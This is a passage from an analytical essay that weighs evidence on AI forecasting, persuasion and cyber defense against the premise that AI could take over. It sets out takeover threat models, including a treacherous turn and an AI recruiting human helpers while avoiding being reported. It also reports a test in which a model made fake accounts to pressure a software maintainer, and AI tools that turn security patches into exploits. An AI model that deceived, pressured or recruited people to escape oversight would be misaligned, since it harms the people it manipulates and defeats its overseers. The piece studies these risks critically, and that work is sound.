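The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 study of AI risk, also runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

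ForecastBench reports accuracy on an index where someone who always said 50% would score 50, and someone who was always certain and always right would score 100 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the score for giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't. By the autumn of 2026, the best specialised AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models with no special preparation scored a little over 61.

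AI closed the gap with superforecasters slightly sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute had expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the remaining gap at about a year of progress and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The margins of error were wide, and the results fit a tie better than a win for AI.

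Good Judgment disputes even the tie. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, points out that the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024 and that today's AI systems answer entirely different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable every year. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* predicts that this will solve the problem only temporarily. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound, because comparing two groups that never answered the same question can't settle which is better.

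Another problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters the benchmark had tested by 11 August had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. A program that repeated the price would therefore have done about as well as the best of them, so a tie between people and AI on those questions is poor evidence that either has much judgement to add.

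The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of these difficulties. Ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of ten bots answer the same questions. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones can't earn a bot its place. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it, while the bots answer in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts. For each question with a yes-or-no answer, the bot team's score is

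100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

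A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did. By the summer of 2026, the difference was about a quarter of one percent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculated that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by luck more than nine times in ten. Individual Pros still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

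Hatch objects that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. This matters less for testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than for deciding who the world's best forecasters are, because their prediction is about trained people working in teams, and the Pros fit that description well.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition of about fifty questions, are similar but noisier. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

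Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly, because they predicted that AI would not surpass humans and it has now matched them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified.

### Will AI stop here or keep going?

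The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He later described two patterns that might appear in the next year or two. AI could level off at or slightly above the best humans, which would suggest that people were already near a basic limit, or it could keep improving until it far surpassed them. He gave continued improvement a 70% chance in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*

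Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of sports results and film takings, made the case for a limit. Prediction markets in that study beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films, so perhaps there was little left to predict. Alexander replied that sport is a bad guide because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Nobody designs wars or elections to be unpredictable. The markets' Brier score on sports was only 0.04 better than always guessing 50%, while the Pros' score on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions was 0.13 better.

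This reply shows that geopolitics is easier to predict than sport, but it doesn't show that anyone can do better than the Pros. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the Pros score about 0.12. Nobody knows how much of that 0.12 better forecasting could eliminate.

Alexander estimates the room for improvement by analogy, on a scale where Pros score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score about 100. The last column gives his figures converted into Metaculus's head-to-head score.

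| If AI could beat the best people by as much as... | AI's highest score | Probability it would give to an event that happens, when the market says 50% | Lead over the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction markets beat simple models | 56 | 54% | 8 points |
| the best team of forecasters beats ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 11 points |
| chess programs beat grandmasters | 85 | 62% | 22 points |

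He describes much of this as napkin arithmetic. The chess estimate is the least convincing, because chess has no luck or hidden information. Grandmasters' losses to computers show that people miss a great deal that could be worked out from the board, but they don't show how much of next year's politics anyone could predict now. The small size of the gains in the table is more interesting, because even on the most generous estimate, the AI would be far from knowing the future.

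Data could distinguish the two patterns fairly soon. According to Alexander, bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month on this scale, and the best had reached about 31 by July 2026. At that rate, the best bots would reach about 57 by the end of 2028, just above his lowest estimate of the limit. If they were still around 40 by then even though AI had kept improving at other things, the sceptics would have a strong case.

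A good test would need many questions. Metaculus's spring contest had 99, which gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. On the same assumptions, 300 questions would reduce the margin to about 2 points, enough to detect an 8-point lead easily. Measuring a lead to within one point would take about 1,300. If an AI team led a strong human team by 8 points over 300 geopolitical questions, and did so again the next season, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong on any reasonable reading of "meaningfully". If the AI team's lead stayed below 2 points over three years and more than a thousand questions, that would be good evidence of a ceiling for questions of this kind.

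The human team would have to work without advanced AI. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use it for research and analysis. If AI became much better than people, those forecasters could keep up by copying its answers, and the tie would look like a ceiling on prediction.

Tournament questions also differ from the ones a planner most needs to answer. Most resolve within a few months, and they are about what will happen, whereas a planner has to know what would happen if it took a given action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at questions that begin with "if". Researchers he spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters on these. The institute is now using a computer strategy game to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game,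 change one decision and see what difference it makes.

A good record on ordinary questions also doesn't carry over to every kind of question. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but AI solved one. An AI planning a takeover would have to forecast events at least as unfamiliar as that.

### Limits that no intelligence can remove

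Some limits on prediction come from the world and would apply to any forecaster. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the present is wrong by *e*, and the error doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it has grown to

*e* × 2<sup>t/T</sup>.

If an initial error *e* doubles every *T* days, it reaches *E*, the size at which the forecast becomes useless, after *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E* ÷ *e*) days. Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately therefore adds only about ten doubling times, since log<sub>2</sub>(1,000) is about ten. If errors double every two days, that is about 20 more days of useful forecasts. Another year would require measurements about 10<sup>55</sup> times more accurate, which no amount of intelligence could achieve.

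The weather is even harder to predict than this formula implies, because its smallest disturbances grow fastest. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

Yet forecasts still had room to improve well within that limit. Since about 1980, weather forecasts have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade, so a five-day forecast is now about as accurate as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. Skilled people made the earlier forecasts with the best computers of their day, and their successors still did better, so long effort by skilled people is weak evidence that they are close to the limit.

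Chaos would also lead us to expect slow gains of this kind, because extending a forecast slightly is easy but extending it much further quickly becomes impractical. If errors double every two days, one more day of useful forecasts requires an initial error about 29% smaller, but ten more days require one 32 times smaller.

It is uncertain how far this applies to human affairs, because nobody has measured how quickly forecasting errors double in politics. A candidate's illness, which is hard to foresee, might decide an election, but the number of pensioners in ten years is fairly easy to predict. Errors can also grow slowly in a chaotic system. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

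Chaos thus gives good reason to think that a ceiling exists for many questions, but little reason to place it just above today's best forecasters. Experts' past results have understated how well people can forecast. As Harford recounts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock concluded in 2005 that experts on politics and economics predicted events barely better than chance, but ten years later he and Dan Gardner described a group of people who predicted events reliably.

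### Could an AI think its way to better predictions?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that an AI could not greatly improve its predictions just by modifying itself, and that this makes an intelligence explosion unlikely. He started from Bostrom's own model, in which

rate of improvement = effort put into improvement ÷ difficulty of improvement.

If an AI works on improving itself, the effort it applies rises with its intelligence. Its intelligence grows exponentially if the difficulty of improvement stays constant, but growth becomes linear if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence. Benthall argued that prediction is part of becoming more intelligent in any field, and that an AI can't easily improve its predictions by working on itself.

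He modelled prediction with Bayes' rule, which gives an AI four ways to improve.

| What the AI could improve | Why Benthall thought this was limited | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | Nothing can be more accurate than a perfect calculation | Real systems only approximate one, and may be far from it |
| Speed | Its hardware sets a maximum | It could find faster methods, or rent more hardware |
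| Starting beliefs | By definition these do not come from data, so it can't improve them intelligently | A model that has learned from millions of past events starts each new question with well-informed beliefs |
| Data | It has to get these from the outside world | An AI with internet access can do so |

Metaculus's spring contest partly tests this. It included eight pairs, each made up of two bots with the same model, and the bot that spent longer reasoning scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, for example, it scored 11.3 and the other bot scored 4.6. Changing the service that a bot used to search for news made no clear difference. All the bots answered the same questions, so these results are not fully independent, but they suggest that AI could still get a good deal more out of the information it already has.

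Benthall's argument is strongest against an AI that is cut off from the world and tries to predict the future by reasoning alone. Today's forecasting systems can look up new information. To answer one question in the Metaculus Cup, for example, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic published by Ethiopia's electoral board. The argument is also weak when applied to mathematics, where an AI can make progress without collecting data about the world.

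Benthall did not claim his argument was decisive, and he accepted that the outcome depends on how expensive data and hardware are to obtain. If the cost of useful data rises steeply, AI's forecasts might improve slowly even without a hard limit. Slow improvement would count against a sudden jump in ability, and so against Bostrom's scenario of one system pulling far ahead. But it would not show that AI must stop near the human level, because even linear growth eventually passes any fixed point.

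### Would a ceiling prevent a takeover?

If AI never forecasts world events much better than a good human team, that limit would most affect plans that depend on long chains of correct predictions. If an AI had to guess ten reactions in advance and had a 70% chance of being right about each, its plan would work less than 3% of the time.

It would not have to plan that way. An AI that could recover from nine out of ten wrong guesses by changing course would get through all ten stages about 74% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for an AI that repairs its own mistakes. Speed would help it recover. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and a forecast that Alexander bought from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and cost $8. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that where superhuman speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor,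 people can get it from narrow tools they build, while keeping overall control. But reactors behave in well-understood ways, and it would be harder to build such a tool to counter an opponent that changes its methods.

An AI could also make events more predictable by influencing them. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them go there. An AI that already controlled a company's money or a country's communications would therefore need less foresight than one that was just starting out.

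Even forecasts no better than a person's could bring in resources if they were cheap enough. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He said it could not do this again because it had already taken most of the easy profits and other people's bots were now competing for the rest. Defenders could also use cheap forecasts to look for signs of an attack.

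A ceiling on prediction near the human level would only slightly weaken Karnofsky's argument from numbers, or scenarios in which people hand over control gradually. It would weaken the comparison with Stockfish more, because AI could not see much further ahead than people in politics or war. It would also make Bostrom's treacherous turn riskier for the AI, which has to judge correctly when it is strong enough to win. If it often misjudged this, people would have a better chance of catching a failed attempt, and an AI that understood its own uncertainty might not try.

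Someone might estimate that a lasting ceiling on forecasting is about twice as likely if the takeover premise is false as if it is true. If they started out 75% confident in the premise, seeing such a ceiling should lower their confidence to about 60%.

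## Do measured limits on persuasion weaken the takeover premise?

An AI that can't run power stations or chip factories by itself needs people's help. In Karnofsky's scenario it recruits or bribes allies to rent property, and Mowshowitz's imagined AI of 1823 wins by talking people into building what it lacks. A gradual handover also depends on trust, since somebody has to decide to let AI run a company or a ministry. These routes would all be harder if AI never became much more persuasive than a skilled person.

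Persuasion can mean slightly shifting the opinions of millions of people, as an election campaign does, or winning over a few well-placed people, such as an engineer with access to a data centre. It can also mean getting someone to act against their own interests, which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. Nearly all the large experiments measure opinion change among the general public, while a takeover would probably depend more on recruiting particular people and getting them to act against their own interests.

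### Single messages seem to level off

The best evidence for a ceiling on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They recruited 25,982 American adults and showed most of them one message of 150 to 250 words about a policy issue. Some messages came from human researchers and the rest from 24 language models of very different sizes. They measured a message's effect as the difference in average agreement, in percentage points, between its readers and a control group that read nothing.

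The researchers measured a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns in training. Their main result was roughly

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion),

so a model ten times as large is about 2.9 points more persuasive. On this curve each further point requires a much bigger model, but there is no maximum. An S-shaped curve that does level off fitted the data somewhat better. For a model with 30 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion, the first curve implies a gain of 5.8 points and the S-shaped one a gain of only 1.25. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that single messages may soon reach "an effective ceiling", but this relies on extending a curve far beyond the models they tested.

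They also found a likely reason for the levelling off. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote clear messages that stayed on topic, and the best models already did this every time. That explains why one source of improvement has run out, but it doesn't rule out more persuasive messages.

### What makes AI persuasive in conversation

The same group's next study suggests that the ceiling was partly due to testing single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

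| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method applied to leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
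| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Training a small open model for persuasion made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A test that uses only ordinary commercial models could therefore show a plateau that a developer, or an AI able to train its successor, could exceed with fairly few resources.

The small gain from personal information agrees with most other work. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that tailoring GPT-4's messages to each reader made no significant difference, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit either. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an experiment in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly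 more persuasive. These models all knew very little about the people they were talking to. In the conversation study, they had at most a statement of the person's views and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that had handled someone's email for a year would know far more, so these results are weak evidence about how well AI could persuade a particular engineer.

Some gains in persuasion also came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, though, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent facts. The experiment tested only false claims in short political arguments, not lies about who one is or what one wants.

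Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

### AI against campaign adverts

In early 2025 AI was about as persuasive as a good campaign video. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a person or as an AI. In the second experiment, a newer model was no more persuasive than adverts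 of 30 to 60 seconds.

By that August, AI was more persuasive than human adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On immigration, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a human advert. On the minimum wage, AI raised it by 13.6 points and an advert by 5.9, although the advert figure is an adjusted estimate from the earlier study. The study also found that telling a model to use facts made Claude more persuasive but GPT less so, which means the technique is less dependable than the larger British study suggested.

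Better models may not be the whole explanation, because the typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation in the first pair of experiments and more than 600 in the later ones. A separate 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* tested 12 models across three elections and found that AI could shift voters' preferences. But as Chen, Kalla and Le point out, it took its figures for human adverts from older research.

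### AI against expert persuaders

A skilled person in conversation is a fairer opponent for AI than an advert, which can't respond. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations in total. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

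| Persuader | Average change in attitude, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |

After allowing for chance, none of the 275 debaters and members of the public did better than the average AI. The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI that beat them and seeing what it would have said in their place. Coaching cut AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against AI's results in the same experiment, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

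The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to response lengths and delays similar to those of human debaters. It then tied with the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Without these limits, it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

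This suggests that AI is no better than the best debaters at choosing words, and wins by producing many more of them. That could lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that people lose to computers mainly because they are slow. But an AI trying to persuade someone would have no reason to slow down. The result would matter more in a courtroom or a meeting, where people speak at the same pace and a flood of facts might be unwelcome. The humans here also had to type every message during the conversation and didn't know the people they were persuading. A trusted colleague might do much better.

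When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A single conversation would therefore be a poor way to secure an ally for a long campaign. Nobody has yet tested the effect of weekly conversations over a year.

### Getting people to act

Changing what people say they believe is different from getting them to do something. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. When the participants got another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

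Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to AI made them 12.8 points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to use facts worked well for changing attitudes but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The comparison covered only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so the researchers could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. Even so, a limit on how much AI can change people's attitudes would not show a limit on how much it can change what they do.

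AI mostly got signatures from people who already agreed with the petition. This is closer to recruiting sympathisers than to converting opponents, but a takeover might need only sympathisers. However, people give up very little by signing a petition or giving away a few pence, and neither experiment shows that AI could get anyone to risk a job or a prison sentence.

### Has anyone found a ceiling?

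If persuasion had a ceiling, AI's persuasive effect would rise with its general ability and then level off while ability kept growing. The single-message study found something like this. The evidence on conversation is mixed. Among the open models in the 2025 study, which had all received the same later training, persuasiveness rose steadily with computing power. The leading companies' models showed no reliable trend, probably because each company trains its models differently.

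Results from different years hint that gains in persuasiveness are slowing. The newer GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points in that study, and the models in the contests with experts, most of them newer still, averaged 12.9. The small gap is weak evidence because the issues and control groups differed.

The scale can also make persuasion look more limited than it is. Someone who already agrees at 80 out of 100 can move only 20 points, however good the argument. In the contests with experts, AI's lead over people was 8.7 points among participants who began fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who began fairly supportive. A good test would therefore concentrate on opponents, use the same issues every year and include models trained to persuade. It would also need several thousand conversations per model, because ten times the computing power added only 1.6 points and groups of about 1,000 conversations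 left margins of error nearly that big.

### Reaching people outside the laboratory

Experimenters pay participants to read what the AI writes. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 wrote at least two messages. They calculated that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

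They also estimated that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison favours AI because it assumes that adverts are only 1% as effective in real life as in a survey, the lowest estimate from 12 campaign experts, while the chatbot keeps its full effect. The experts' median estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter.

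Attention is less of an obstacle for an AI that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If 100 million of them had one persuasive conversation, and the lasting effect was again 5 points, about five million would still hold their new view weeks later. Researchers and journalists might notice, since they regularly test what popular chatbots say about politics.

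Participants in these experiments heard only one side. In an election, voters also hear from rivals, and the effects of two equally persuasive AIs on opposite sides might largely cancel out. This protects people against a takeover only if some capable AIs argue for the human side, and Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on the same condition.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

Influence campaigns show what happens when people use AI to persuade a public that has not volunteered. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped such campaigns produce material but not reach people with it in a credible way. Many later campaigns had the same problem reaching people. One spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI put it in the lowest category of its impact scale because the posts stayed on one platform and hardly anyone responded.

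OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two campaigns that did better. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian one 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one 4, while few earlier campaigns had scored above 2. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America under an invented director, "Mia Clark". During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their batches of social media comments drew little reaction.

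These ratings measure how far a story spread, not how many people believed it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) considers it an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion. People also ran both operations. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the operations closely resembled campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The operations are therefore poor evidence that AI can sway a nation.

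They are better evidence about recruitment. The Russian centre's local staff apparently did research in good faith without knowing whom they worked for, and editors published articles under the names of people who did not exist. An AI could likewise recruit human helpers by hiring them for ordinary-looking work, without persuading anyone to betray humanity.

### How many helpers, and how many reports?

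Recruiting a few people is risky because anyone who refuses might tell someone. Suppose an AI approaches strangers one after another, and that each has a probability *h* of helping and *r* of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that the AI gets a helper before anyone reports it is

*h* ÷ (*h* + *r*).

If one person in a thousand would help the AI and one in a hundred would report it, the AI would have a 1 in 11 chance of finding a helper before the first report. If it disguised its purpose so well that only one in a thousand reported it, that chance would rise to 1 in 2, but its chance of finding five helpers before the first report would still be only about 3%. A single report might not stop the AI if nobody took the report seriously.

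So the number of people who become suspicious matters as much as the number who agree, but almost none of the experiments measure it. Discouragingly, in the contests with experts, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

### Could any result count against the premise?

Proponents can fairly say that a small average change in political attitudes is weak evidence of how well AI would use deception, bribery or a relationship lasting years. Bribery, for example, needs hardly any persuasive skill. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model made fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer of a software project, a tactic that no attitude survey would measure.

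But the reply has to apply in both directions. If small effects on attitudes are weak evidence about a takeover, so is AI's victory over champion debaters. Someone with 75% confidence in the takeover premise might have given AI a 70% chance of winning if the premise is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Their confidence should then have risen to about 78% when AI won, and should have fallen to about 69% if it had lost. A proponent who treats the victory as a major warning, but would have dismissed a defeat, is protecting the premise from counterevidence.

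Limits on persuasion would count most against a story like Mowshowitz's. They might hardly affect a gradual handover, since people could come to rely on AI because it was useful, without needing to be persuaded.

### An experiment that would be informative

A better experiment would give participants something to lose and enough time to form a relationship with whoever was trying to persuade them. Researchers could hire 900 people for three months of part-time remote work and promise each a £500 bonus for keeping an access code secret. Everyone would work daily with a partner they knew only through text. A third would be paired with an AI trained to persuade, a third with a person experienced in testing companies' security by tricking their staff, and a third with an ordinary AI assistant that never asked for the code. At some point the persuasive AI and the human testers would try to get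 the code, and they could lie or offer small payments. The researchers would count how many people gave up the code and how many reported the attempt.

Participants would have to consent beforehand to the possibility that someone would try to deceive them. The researchers would ban threats and sexual or medical manipulation, screen out vulnerable people, let anyone leave with full pay and refund every lost bonus at the end. An ethics committee would need to approve the plan and be able to stop it. The warning would put people on their guard, so the results would probably understate how often such attempts succeed in ordinary life. But the warning would affect the human and AI groups alike, and 300 people in each group would be enough to show a clear difference if 10% gave up the code in one and 20% in the other.

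Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the curve flattens. A refuting condition would be that, by the end of 2030, the strongest AI had never done better than the human experts, at least ten people had reported it for each one who gave up the code, and neither figure had moved in AI's favour while its general ability kept rising. Someone who is 75% confident in the takeover premise might give this result a 25% chance if the premise is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The result should then lower their confidence to about 56%, and any other result should raise it to about 85%.

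## Could defensive success or material obstacles refute the takeover premise?

The takeover premise depends partly on how well people could resist. Defenders will have their own AI, and people run the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that keep every AI system working. If defenders kept beating the best AI attackers, or if AI still needed people to run this infrastructure for decades, that would count against the premise.

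Defensive success means that attacks by the best AI fail more often, cost more or do less harm as both sides gain better AI. Peace alone doesn't show this. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. For example, nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, yet no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, partly because governments fear retaliation.

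### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled the effect of growing investment by both sides in two kinds of conflict: ground invasions, and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

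A simple calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share *x* of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker is then left with an average of

100 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that it has at least one |
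|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Most of the flaws an attacker finds are new to the defender when both sides find few, but as both come to find nearly all of them, the defender will already have fixed almost everything the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this pattern might help explain the effects of AI that mainly scales up what people can already do. If so, a few years of growing damage from AI attacks would be weak evidence that attackers will win in the long run.

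The defender loses its advantage if it falls behind in finding or fixing flaws. If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds 99% of them but the defender only 90%, the attacker can still use about ten. If both find 99% but the defender fixes only half of the ones it finds in time, the attacker can use about 50.

### Has AI helped defenders find and fix flaws?

In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian companies that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws,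 found about half as many in these companies' software and moved to other companies' products.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. If attackers had exploited 6 of 100 disclosed flaws before and 6 of 300 afterwards, the share would have fallen from 6% to 2% even though they exploited just as many. Still, the much longer list of published flaws didn't help them exploit more. Mosk also found that attackers had begun exploiting a smaller proportion of flaws by the time of disclosure, as one would expect if defenders were finding them first. This is good evidence that early access helped defenders keep up, but it doesn't show that attacks became less harmful.

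Other counts are less encouraging. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. The next month, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could trace only 217 fixes to the project after seven months. The numbers may use different definitions, and they don't necessarily contradict Mosk. Companies usually disclose a flaw when they have a fix for it, so disclosure data would miss a backlog of unfixed flaws.

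Fixes also create work for the people who have to install them. The Stack's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026) reported that Microsoft had released nearly 1,000 fixes in one monthly batch, and more so far in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

### Fixes have to arrive before attacks

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who hasn't installed it at greater risk. Working out an attack from a fix used to require scarce experts. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent fixes for the Firefox browser and 21 for Windows, and the model built eight working attacks from each set. The slowest of the Windows attacks took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies often need much longer to install a fix, because they have to check that it won't crash their systems and may have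 to take services offline.

Less restricted models can do this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, built attacks for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI tool designed for the same purpose. Some real attacks are already fast. According to Digital Today, attackers used a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, less than ten hours after its disclosure.

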